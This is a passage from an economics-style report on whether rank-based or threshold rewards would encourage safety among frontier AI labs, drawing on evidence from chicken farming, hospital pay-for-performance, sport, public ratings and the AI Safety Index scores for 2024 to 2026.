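Companies employ people to calculate whether a prize is worth pursuing, so they may give up on a hopeless one sooner than the disadvantaged players in Bull and colleagues' experiment did. But the classroom experiment may understate how well relative rewards would work for labs, because a student may hold back to protect a friend's grade, while a lab's investors would probably not accept a worse ranking to spare a rival.

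The stakes were also small. The prize in the AI race experiment was £2, and the students in Innsbruck earned about €9 each. The pickers could double their daily pay, and they gave the clearest evidence that laggards stop trying. This suggests that discouragement persists when the money matters to people, but an extra day's pay is far less than a prize worth billions of dollars.

The shops were the most like companies, since several people had to work together to win. But head office chose their products, prices and advertising, so their managers could do little except urge staff to sell more. None of these experiments gave contestants the choices open to a lab's managers, who can move researchers and computing power between safety and capability, delay a release or lobby to change the test.

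None of these experiments combined a capability race with a reward for safety, which is the situation labs would face. Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game to include both. In some pairs, the player with fewer Unsafe moves would get a bonus. In others, each player who stayed below a set number of Unsafe moves would get one. With head starts assigned at random, the experiment would show which bonus better deters the trailing player from choosing Unsafe.

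## Field evidence from farms, hospitals, sport and coding contests

Chicken farmers, hospitals and racing drivers have competed for money under rank-based rules, and for some the rule changed while they were competing. They had more at stake than a student or a fruit picker does. But researchers rarely decided who faced which rule, so a difference between two groups or two periods may have a cause other than the rule.

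### Chicken farmers paid by rank, then by margin

US chicken companies hire independent growers to raise most of their birds. The company supplies chicks, feed and medicine, and the grower supplies buildings and labour. The company pays each grower by the pound, at a rate that depends on how cheaply they raised the flock compared with other growers.

*Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) studies a company that changed how it paid its growers. The data cover 75 growers and 1,174 flocks from November 1981 to December 1985, according to lecture slides on the study (Kirstein, 2009, *Turniertheorie*). Until June 1984, the company ranked growers whose flocks went to slaughter within the same ten days. The bottom quarter usually earned 2.6 cents a pound, and each higher quarter earned 0.3 cents more, so the top quarter earned about a third more than the bottom. Under the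 new rule, a grower with average costs earned 3.2 cents a pound. The rate rose or fell in proportion to how far a grower's costs were from the average, but never fell below 2.6 cents.

The company also raised everyone's pay once under each rule without changing the differences between growers. Performance did not change either time, which supports Lazear and Rosen's prediction that effort depends on the spread between prizes and not on their level. Performance did change when the company switched rules, but no growers stayed on the old rule for comparison, so better chicks or feed could have been responsible.

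Under the ranking, weaker growers' costs varied more than stronger growers' did, as they would if weaker growers were gambling to catch up. If the ranking caused this, the difference should have disappeared under the proportional rule, but it didn't. Kirstein suggests that the minimum rate still protected weak growers when a gamble failed. Alternatively, growers with less skill or older buildings may get erratic results under any rule. The study is therefore weak evidence that ranking made laggards take risks.

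The company seems to have worried about unequal contests. Under the ranking, it gave better growers larger flocks, which tend to perform worse, and it influenced who competed with whom through when it delivered chicks. It did less of both under the proportional rule, where a weaker grower gains as much from an improvement as a stronger one does.

Under the pay rule that most companies now use, unequal groups might even raise effort. Vukina and Zheng (2008), in *Homogenous and Heterogenous Contestants in Piece Rate Tournaments*, studied 356 growers and 3,247 flocks at a company that used it. The formula is

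pay = (base rate + b × (group's average cost per pound − own cost per pound)) × pounds produced

A weak grower in the group raises the average cost, which raises the others' pay per pound and gives them a reason to produce more. A strong grower lowers the average, but by less. A mixed group therefore works harder than a uniform group of the same average ability. Vukina and Zheng derived this result from a model fitted to the data, since they did not observe a company that deliberately mixed its groups.

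### Whether growers would do better under a fixed standard

Many growers dislike tournaments because their pay depends on who else is in their group. Some reformers want to force companies to compare growers with a fixed standard instead. *Regulating Broiler Contracts* (Tsoulouhas and Vukina, 2001) analysed this proposal in theory ("broilers" are chickens raised for meat). Under a fixed standard, growers would lose the protection that tournaments give them against shocks that hurt every flock, such as a heatwave. The paper found that growers' incomes could become less stable, with no gain in welfare, if the company could still set the piece rate. If the regulator also controlled the rate, both income stability and welfare could improve.

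Levy and Vukina (2004), in *The League Composition Effect in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Players*, showed that whether tournaments are better than piece rates also depends on whether growers keep meeting the same rivals. Bad weather averages out over many flocks, but a grower who stays in a strong group is at a disadvantage every time. Piece rates are therefore better if groups are fixed and the relationship lasts long enough. In their data on North Carolina growers, the groups changed more or less at random, and they concluded that banning tournaments would do harm.

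Frontier labs would resemble growers in a fixed group, because each would face the same few rivals every year. The case for a fixed standard is therefore stronger for a long-running safety scheme than for a chicken company. But both chicken papers concern pay that rises with every improvement, so they do not show that a single pass mark would work as well.

### Hospitals that competed for a place in the top fifth

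Medicare ran a closer test of rank against a threshold. In October 2003, it began paying hospitals bonuses for good care through the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. More than 250 hospitals volunteered. Their scores covered heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements, and mostly measured whether staff followed recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients.

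Spain and Bernard (2011), in *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration*, describe how the rules changed:

- **From October 2003**, the top tenth of hospitals in each clinical area earned an extra 2% on their basic Medicare payments for those patients, and the next tenth earned 1%. In the third year, Medicare also began to fine hospitals that scored below a level based on the bottom fifth's results in the first year.
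- **From October 2006**, every hospital that reached the median score of two years earlier earned a bonus. Among these hospitals, the top fifth by score earned more, and so did those with the largest improvements.

*The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals* (Werner, Kolstad and colleagues, 2011) compared 260 hospitals in the scheme with 780 similar hospitals outside it, using their scores for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The participating hospitals improved faster at first. More than half reached a high score, compared with fewer than a third of the others. By 2008, the fifth year, the two groups did not differ significantly.

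The main weakness of this comparison is that the hospitals chose to join, and those that did may have been keener to improve. The comparison may also understate the scheme's effect, because hospitals outside it had begun to publish their scores at about the same time, which gave them their own reason to improve. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so the other hospitals could catch up once the participants had little room left to improve.

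### Did the weakest hospitals improve more after 2006?

Medicare changed its pay-for-performance rules partly to encourage hospitals with low scores to improve. Ryan, Blustein and Casalino found no evidence that the change led these hospitals to improve more (*Medicare's Flagship Test Of Pay-For-Performance Did Not Spur More Rapid Quality Improvement*).

The new rules were badly designed for laggards, because a hospital could earn the improvement bonus only if it had also reached the old median. One that improved greatly from a very low score might get nothing. Hospitals just above the median had the strongest incentives, but they improved no more than the others, which suggests that the design was not the only problem. Hospitals may not have worked out which bonuses they could win, or may not have thought them worth the effort.

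The bonus for reaching the median also became easy to earn. According to Spain and Bernard, by the fourth year often more than 90% of hospitals received it, because scores had risen so much in two years. Drugov and colleagues' theory suggests that a standard draws the most effort when about half the contestants pass. Medicare raised the standard every year, but always to a level that most hospitals had already exceeded.

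The ranking had the opposite problem, since it separated hospitals with almost the same scores. Hospitals in the second tenth earned a bonus for high performance, while those in the third did not. For hip and knee replacements, the gap between the score thresholds for these two groups shrank from 1.10 points in the second year to 0.34 in the fourth.

Many of the weakest hospitals had left by then. The table shows how many of the hospitals that scored highest and lowest in the first year no longer had a score in the fourth.

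| Clinical area | Top fifth in year 1: no score in year 4 | Bottom fifth in year 1: no score in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 8% | 35% |
| Heart bypass | 15% | 33% |
| Heart failure | 10% | 27% |
| Pneumonia | 4% | 25% |
| Hip and knee replacement | 9% | 2% |

Some hospitals lacked a score because they had too few patients or their data failed a check. But Spain and Bernard conclude that weak hospitals tended to drop out and so avoided the risk of a fine. A voluntary safety scheme for AI labs could lose its worst performers in the same way, which would raise the average score even if no lab became safer.

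The 2006 change did affect who got paid. *The Effect of Phase 2 of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration*, by Ryan, Blustein and colleagues, compared hospitals with the most and the fewest disadvantaged patients and found that the gap in their chances of receiving any bonus narrowed by 28 percentage points. A sponsor can therefore spread its rewards much more widely without getting more improvement from the contestants it hoped to help.

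Harvard Gazette's *Paying hospitals to improve doesn't work* (2012) describes a study that compared death rates among more than 6 million patients at hospitals inside and outside the bonus scheme. The researchers found no effect on death rates, even for the two conditions where the bonus depended partly on deaths. Weak hospitals in the scheme improved about as much as weak hospitals outside it. Medicare later extended payment for performance to hospitals across the country. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* reports that in the first four years, death rates did not improve more at hospitals that faced a greater risk of a penalty.

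### The English version

The National Health Service copied the Premier scheme in north-west England in October 2008, and all 24 eligible hospital trusts joined. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scheme moved in stages from rewarding rank to rewarding hospitals that met a threshold. In the first year, the top quarter of hospitals earned a 4% bonus and the next quarter 2%. For the next six months, hospitals earned a bonus if they beat the first year's median. From April 2010, the health service withheld part of each hospital's income and paid it only if the hospital reached a level based on its own first-year score. The total at stake stayed at £3.2 million a year.

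During the first 18 months, the death rate for patients with the targeted conditions fell by 0.88 percentage points relative to the rest of England. Two other statistical methods gave smaller falls of 0.74 and 0.45 points, though the 0.45-point fall could be due to chance. Researchers found no lasting effect after April 2010.

This is consistent with ranking having worked better, and hospital staff told interviewers that competition had put strong pressure on them. But the 18 months include half a year under the median rule, and no region kept the ranking after 2010, so nobody can separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of time. Improvement may slow after a scheme's first year whatever the rule. In the US scheme, most scores rose fastest in the first year and more slowly in the next two, while Medicare still paid by rank.

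Britteon and colleagues also looked at emergency patients whose conditions earned no bonus. Among those whose doctors treated no targeted patients, the death rate rose by 0.32 percentage points compared with other regions. The death rate fell slightly for each additional targeted patient a doctor treated, perhaps because doctors applied what they had learned. The rise is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts if hospitals moved resources towards the care that paid. The fall suggests that an AI lab's work on a scored danger might also teach it something about an unscored one.

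### Golfers, hockey teams and programmers against stronger rivals

The best-known field evidence that a dominant contestant discourages others comes from sport. In *Quitters Never Win*, Jennifer Brown (2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. An abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, reports that higher-skilled players took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods took part. Lower-skilled players' scores did not change. They had little chance of winning anyway, so his presence made little difference to their prospects.

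A good professional takes about 280 strokes in a tournament, so the effect is only about 0.3%. Course difficulty might explain it, because Woods chose where to play and might have preferred harder courses, where everyone's scores are worse. But the effect disappeared when Woods was playing badly, according to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons*, even though the courses had not become easier. Brown found no evidence that rivals took more risks or felt intimidated, and concluded that they did not try as hard.

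Later work casts doubt on this well-known golf evidence for the discouragement effect. Connolly and Rendleman (2014) found that Brown's results did not hold up when they changed the sample. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) reports that between 1998 and 2001 players scored 0.46 strokes per round worse than normal when paired with Woods, with a much smaller effect, if any, on the rest of the field. That looks more like intimidation than a rational decision to give up, since everyone in the tournament competes with Woods for the prize, whether or not they are paired with him. But Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's nearly random pairings and found no harm from playing alongside Woods.

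*Incentive Effects in Asymmetric Tournaments* reports that German professional ice hockey games were less intense when the teams were less evenly matched, and that only the stronger team reduced its effort. In Lazear and Rosen's model, both teams should cut back equally. The weaker team may have kept trying for reasons the model leaves out, such as pride or its supporters, or the stronger team may need less effort to control a game.

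Coding contests provide a cleaner comparison because the organisers assigned contestants to groups at random. In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) analysed 2,775 programmers in 755 contests. In larger groups, most contestants performed worse, but the most skilled performed better. An extra rival lowers an average programmer's already small chance of winning. The best programmer still expects to win, but is more likely to face a close rival and has to work harder to stay ahead.

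The random assignment makes it unlikely that harder problems or keener entrants explain the pattern. But the study varied the number of rivals, not the size of the gap between two known competitors, and it covered only short contests between individuals. The result suggests that if AI labs competed in a safety tournament, a new entrant could make the leader work harder and most of the others do less.

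### Prize money and crashes in motor racing

Motor racing is closer to the capability race than to a contest for safety, since drivers win by going fast and may cause accidents by trying too hard. Becker and Huselid (1992) studied 44 drivers in 28 of the 29 races in the 1990 season of NASCAR, the US stock car series, in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*. They measured the prize spread as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 finishers and those of everyone else. The spread ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000.

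Drivers appeared to perform better when the spread was larger, but almost all the gain came below the average spread of about $11,400. The performance measure, a weakness of the study, multiplied each driver's finishing position by a factor for the winner's speed. Drivers cannot all finish higher at once, so a general improvement had to come mainly from faster winners, and winners' speeds also depend on the track. Becker and Huselid controlled for track length but not for features such as the steepness of the bends.

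A better measure was available for 24 teams in the IMSA sports car series, where some races last a fixed time and each team's average speed is known. An extra $1,000 of prize spread was associated with an increase in average speed of about 1.9 miles per hour.

The study measured safety by counting the laps that NASCAR drivers had to run slowly while crews cleared the track, usually after an accident. Across all 28 races, the number of slow laps had no clear relationship with the prize spread. But in races with a spread of up to about $14,000, each extra $1,000 went with about five fewer slow laps. In races with a larger spread, each extra $1,000 went with more than four extra slow laps, an increase of over 10%.

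If the pattern is real, a moderate prize makes drivers more careful because they would lose it if they crashed, while a very large one makes risks worth taking. But only three races had spreads well above the usual range, so there is little evidence for the increase in accidents. The increase also became much weaker when Becker and Huselid added the Daytona race, which they had left out because its prizes were so large. They advise readers to treat the safety results very cautiously.

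These drivers also raced under a fixed rule. Officials could order a reckless driver into the pits or out of the race, which limited dangerous driving even when the prizes were largest. The capability prize is far larger relative to a lab's other income than a race prize was relative to a driver's, and few authorities could stop a lab while it competes.

### How far the evidence carries over to a few large labs

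The hockey and coding studies, and Brown's if it is right, support the idea that unequal contests weaken effort, but the affected group varies. In these studies, effort fell among strong golfers, hockey favourites and average programmers, but not among the weakest golfers and hockey teams. The slow fruit pickers in the Pakistani experiment are still the clearest case of laggards giving up. A sponsor of a safety tournament should therefore watch the leading lab and those just behind it, as well as the laggards.

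The hospital results cast doubt on whether a threshold helps poor performers catch up, but the bonuses were small. Werner and colleagues report that Medicare paid participating hospitals just over $48 million in the first five years, or roughly $36,000 per hospital per year. Hospitals eligible for larger bonuses improved more, as did those with healthier finances. A threshold that decided whether a lab could sell its models would put far more money at stake, though a lab short of cash or experienced safety staff might still be unable to respond.

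Hospitals also had less to lose by improving than labs do. Giving a patient aspirin does not let a rival hospital get ahead, whereas a lab that delays a model for testing may lose part of the capability prize. Motor racing is the only one of these cases where contestants traded safety for speed, and its safety evidence comes from 28 races.

Medicare had an established list of good practice to score care against, but higher scores did not reduce deaths. Chicken companies measure the feed and weight they pay for. AI evaluators have no agreed list and no measure as simple as weight, so a lab's score could rise for years before anyone learned whether its models had become less dangerous.

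With so few frontier labs, evaluators also could not match each participant with three similar outsiders, as Werner and colleagues did for hospitals.

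## How firms respond to public ratings and relative regulation

Many organisations receive public grades with no money attached. A good grade then benefits an organisation only if customers, investors or regulators act on it, and AI labs benefit from a good reputation in the same way. Some governments have also used grades, or comparisons between firms, to regulate whole industries.

### Polluting companies with bad grades

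KLD Research & Analytics, a US firm that rated companies for socially minded investors, listed each company's environmental "strengths", such as clean energy, and "concerns", such as heavy emissions. In 2001 it began rating every company in an index of the 1,000 largest listed US firms, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000. Because KLD chose companies by size, those already cleaning up could not volunteer for a rating.

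Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to test whether a poor grade changes a company's behaviour. According to the summary by Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, newly rated firms with poor grades (at least one concern and no strengths) cut their toxic emissions more than unrated firms and firms with better grades did. The poor grades seem to have prompted these cuts.

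But KLD graded companies on a fixed scale instead of ranking them. A company could get rid of a concern whatever its rivals did, so the result is better evidence about fixed grades than about coming last. Some of the improvement may also have been a return to normal, if KLD marked companies down after an unusually dirty year.

Sharkey and Bromley's own analysis of the same ratings covers 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. Firms with poor grades again cut emissions more than unrated firms, but so did firms with better grades, whose estimated cut was larger. Taken literally, the estimates imply cuts of 83% for poorly graded firms and 92% for better-graded firms, relative to unrated firms. The estimate for poorly graded firms could be anywhere from 16% to 97%, and it is no longer statistically significant once the regression accounts for how many of a firm's competitors had ratings.

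Even the central figures are hard to believe, though the direction of the effect is more credible. The same regression implies that emissions fell by 58% a year at all firms, whatever their rating. The researchers used the logarithm of emissions, which turns a fall from a few thousand pounds to zero into an enormous change, so a few firms that stopped reporting emissions could have strongly influenced the results.

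In industries with strong competition or heavy regulation, firms with poor grades also cut emissions more as KLD rated more of their competitors. Elsewhere they showed no clear response. These findings rest on little data, since only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations follow a poor grade. It is also unclear whether AI labs resemble the firms that responded. They compete hard, but there are few of them, and governments regulate them far less than chemical plants or paper mills.

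The grades identified bad performers better than good ones. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies graded as having more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke more rules. Graded strengths did not accurately predict pollution or rule-breaking.

### When praise lowers effort

Companies sometimes do less after a good rating. A study of 379 firms in the 1990s found that firms cut charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD rated their philanthropy highly, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where two of the researchers work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) calls this result contrary to expectations, because people usually assume that ratings push poor performers closer to the good ones.

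The researchers attributed this to corporate giving being more controversial then, rather than to firms relaxing once they had comfortably passed a standard. A company may not welcome public praise for something its audience dislikes. A high safety grade could likewise embarrass a lab if an important customer sees caution as an obstacle, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

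Los Angeles County inspected restaurants for years before it told diners the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within two months the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The thresholds were fixed, so every restaurant could earn an A.

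Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by 5.3% where they had to display a hygiene grade card and by 3.9% where display was voluntary, though owners in the voluntary areas may have expected it to become compulsory. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

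Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore examined hospital admissions for food-related illness, and estimated that the cards reduced them by 20%. Governments from New York to South Korea later adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited this figure.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, traced the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California, the largest in the state's history. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, four years before the cards were introduced. The researchers applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their restaurant grading, and found the same "effect". Food-related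 admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in those counties between the years before 1998 and the two years after.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve too. This would explain the data only if restaurants without cards had improved about as much as those with them. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant.

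They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so it still seems likely that diners reacted to the grades. But without the fall in illness, little evidence rules out lenient inspectors as the reason for the higher scores.

A warning aimed only at the worst performers can also affect both customers and firms. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. An alert on the pages of restaurants with poor scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one.

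### Law schools and companies that work on the score

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools against one another. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, drew on interviews with law school staff to describe how the ranking changed the schools. Administrators criticised it at first, but applicants and employers used it, so the schools could not ignore it.

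Many schools studied the ranking's formula to find the components they could change most easily. They set target test scores for each entering class and made admissions decisions to meet them. Some moved weaker applicants to part-time courses that the formula did not count, or gave their own unemployed graduates short-term jobs to improve the school's employment figures. These schools kept competing, but much of their effort did not benefit students.

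*Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, attributes this partly to schools being ranked against each other. One school can rise only if another falls, so each has a reason to spend heavily on improving its numbers, whether or not that improves education. If every school makes the same cosmetic improvement, the order stays the same and the money is wasted.

Grades on a fixed scale can also produce cosmetic changes. In 2020 Refinitiv, a financial data company, changed its environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores to penalise firms that did not report on sustainability. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) found that the firms whose scores fell most then improved them significantly, and that their scores from other raters rose too. The firms did this by publishing sustainability reports, setting up committees and answering ESG surveys.

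The trend may have begun before Refinitiv changed its method, so the new scores might not have caused all of it. But the firms did respond to what the scores measured, which was mostly reporting. A safety rater that gives points for published policies should therefore expect labs to publish more of them.

### Indonesia's five colours

In 1995 Indonesia's environment agency had too few inspectors and too little legal power to enforce its water pollution rules. It began to grade factories by colour instead, in a programme called PROPER. Gold and green went to factories that did better than the law required, blue to those that complied, red to those that fell short, and black to those that had made no serious effort to control their pollution.

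The first round covered 187 factories, and only about a third earned blue or better. The agency publicly praised the five green factories but gave the others six months to improve before it published their names. By then the number of black factories had fallen from six to three.

García, Sterner and Afsah (2007), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared factories in PROPER with factories outside it. They estimated that the programme reduced water pollution concentrations, on two standard measures, by about 32%, and that factories with poor previous compliance responded most strongly. The programme stopped in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis and restarted later, so this estimate covers only its first few years.

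PROPER rates each factory against a fixed standard with several steps, so a factory's colour does not depend on other factories' results, although the programme appears in discussions of relative regulation. A black factory can aim for red or blue without catching the leaders. The result fits the theory that a laggard keeps trying when the next step is close. But the steps may not be the cause, because the same factories also faced publicity for the first time, and bad publicity hurts the lowest-rated factories most.

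### Top Runner and the best product on the market

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency targets by comparing products. Officials find the most efficient model on sale in a product category, allow for expected technical progress and set a target for all manufacturers. Each manufacturer then has several years to bring the average efficiency of the products it sells in that category up to the target.

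The comparison is used only to set the target. After that, manufacturers face a fixed standard, and one company can meet it without pushing another below it. The delay also gives laggards time to copy the leader's technology. Japan's economy ministry reported that household refrigerators became 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, when it had expected about 30%. Nobody knows how much they would have improved without the programme, but the industry beat the target so easily that it was probably within the laggards' reach.

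Top Runner may discourage the leader instead. A manufacturer with one very efficient but expensive model could raise the target for its whole range by selling that model, so it might do better to wait until officials had set the target. For AI, a regulator could require every lab to match today's best safeguards within two years. The leading lab would gain if the rule raised its rivals' costs, but lose if it had to extend its most expensive safeguards to all its products.

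Manufacturers have also exploited allowances in the rules. Japan's fuel economy targets loosen in steps as a car's weight increases. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of cars heavier in response, by an average of 110 kg. A regulator that set looser safety targets for some kinds of AI model would have to watch for labs redesigning models to qualify.

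### Inspecting whoever looks worst

Regulators can also use comparisons to decide whom to inspect. In an audit tournament, firms that look worse than the others are more likely to be inspected. *Regulatory Enforcement with Competitive Endogenous Audit Mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) analyses this method for firms that report their own emissions to a regulator with a limited budget. In theory and in a laboratory experiment, firms reported more honestly than under random inspections.

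Suppose two labs each know of 3 units of faults in their models. Hiding a unit saves a lab 1, but a regulator that inspects the lab finds every hidden fault and fines it 1.5 per unit. The regulator can inspect only one lab. If it chooses at random, the expected fine is 0.75 per unit, so both labs hide everything.

Now suppose the regulator has a rough estimate of how much each lab is hiding, with the usual noise, and inspects the one with the higher estimate. Hiding another unit then also makes an inspection more likely, which puts everything else the lab has hidden at risk. If x is the amount hidden, equal labs go on hiding faults until

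1 = 1.5 × (½ + x × g(0))

This gives 0.59 units each. The last column of the table shows what happens if the estimate makes one lab look 2 units worse than it is.

| Whom the regulator inspects | Faults each lab hides if they look alike | Faults hidden if one looks 2 units worse |
|---|---|---|
| A lab chosen at random | 3 | 3 by each |
| The lab that looks worse | 0.59 | 1.35 by the better-looking lab, 0 by the other |

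The lab that looks worse keeps trying, because the regulator inspects it about two-thirds of the time and it would lose money by hiding anything. Unlike a fine for last place, an inspection only takes up an honest lab's time and disrupts its work. The lab that looks better becomes less honest, so the regulator should still inspect some labs at random.

Audit tournaments reward honest reports rather than safe models, and they need an independent estimate to compare with each report. They add nothing if fines are already large enough to make random inspections work. With two labs and one inspection, a fine of more than 2 per hidden unit would be enough.

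### Who acts on the rating, and what a firm can do about it

Los Angeles restaurants had reason to care about their grades because diners spent more where they saw an A. KLD's readers were mostly socially responsible investors, who owned only part of most companies. This may be why poorly graded firms responded to their competitors' ratings only where customers could easily go elsewhere or regulators already scrutinized them. A safety rating that no government, recruit or large customer uses would give a lab little reason to change.

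To respond to a rating, firms also need changes they can make quickly. Sharkey and Bromley list inexpensive ways factories had cut emissions. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18, and an electrical equipment firm wasted less copper by cutting its wire more precisely. A factory that had already made such changes would have found further cuts more expensive. Labs can easily publish a policy or open a channel for staff to report concerns, but developing a reliable test for deception might take years of research. A rating is therefore likely to produce the easier changes first, and these may be weak evidence of progress on the harder ones.

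A firm can more easily ignore a bad rating if it has others to choose from. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) compares law schools, where a single ranking dominates, with business schools, which several publications rank. A business school could answer a poor result by pointing to a better one. If one rater ranks five equal labs and luck decides the order, each lab has a 20% chance of coming first. With four independent raters, each lab has a 59% chance of coming first in at least one ranking, and can advertise that ranking.

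## Public safety rankings of AI labs since 2024

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety four times since December 2024 in its AI Safety Index. No prize or licence depends on a grade, so a good grade can benefit a company only by improving its reputation.

### Absolute grades that become a ranking

For the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), six academics and the founder of a youth campaign for AI regulation graded nine companies. They used 37 indicators in six domains:

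- **Risk assessment**, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- **Current harms**, including benchmark results and reported incidents
- **Safety frameworks**, a company's published rules for handling dangerous models
- **Existential safety**, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- **Governance and accountability**, including protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing**

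The institute's staff collect public documents, test results and news reports and send each company a survey. Each expert then gives letter grades in the domains they know about and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

The experts grade against absolute standards, so every company could earn an A. But the institute and the press present the results as a ranking. The institute lists the companies from best to worst and reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and that Mistral was "dead last". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called the Index a "semiannual safety ranking", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that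 Anthropic ranked first, with a C+.

A company can earn a better letter grade, which depends only on its own practices, or a higher rank, which also depends on its rivals. Grades above an F are only 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so most companies are close to the next one, as they would be under a standard with several thresholds. Small changes in score can also matter too much. OpenAI's scorecard grade dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions when its score fell by 0.03 points.

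### Scores over four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition and covered six companies. Later editions added three more. Zhipu AI changed its name to Z.ai during this period.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
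| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's score hardly changed, and five of the six companies that scored below it narrowed the gap. DeepSeek narrowed it by 0.08 points, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai each narrowed it by 0.16 to 0.24 points. The sixth company, xAI, lost 0.58 points, almost half its score.

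The apparent pattern of five trailing companies catching up and one giving up depends on the starting date. Between December 2025 and July 2026, every company except Meta lost points, and six of the seven companies behind Anthropic fell further behind it.

xAI's fall does not fit the discouragement effect well. In December 2025 it was fourth, with Z.ai and Meta less than 0.1 points behind. Close rivals should have strengthened its incentive, at least if fourth place was worth having. Most of its fall over the year came from lower grades for current harms, governance and information sharing. Its grade for risk assessment actually rose, from F to D-.

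Existential safety looks more like a contest in which only the leading companies are competing. Over the same year, OpenAI went from F to D+, Anthropic from D to D+ and Google DeepMind from D- to D. The other four companies graded in both years received an F each time. They may have given up, or they may never have cared about the grade. They could also have improved slightly and still received an F, which covers every score below 0.7.

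### Why the scores cannot settle the question

Chatterji and Toffel could compare newly rated polluters with unrated firms, but the Future of Life Institute grades nearly every frontier AI company, so there is no such comparison group. New laws in the EU and several US states were also approaching or taking effect during these years, so a lab that published a safety framework may have been preparing for the law.

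The Index also changed. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the number of experts from seven to six, then eight, then seven. Only four people served on all four panels. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether those four graded a company differently over time.

Suppose four experts grade each domain, and their grades for a given company vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two letter steps. The change in a company's overall score between two editions would then have a standard deviation of 0.20 from chance alone. A change of less than about 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from noise, and only xAI's score changed by more than that between July 2025 and July 2026. The real noise could be smaller, because a returning expert who is always strict lowers both scores, which doesn't affect the change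 between them.

DeepSeek's record suggests that some of the movement in scores comes from the grading. Its score almost tripled in five months, then fell by more than half in the next seven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) warned that it judged companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. The December edition included material on Chinese regulation, which may have made the experts more lenient towards Chinese companies. But those companies' scores fell again in the 2026 edition, which kept such material, so the added material cannot fully explain the changes.

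The scores reward disclosure as well as safety effort. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Some indicators record a company's political position instead of its safety work, such as whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

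### Who answers the survey

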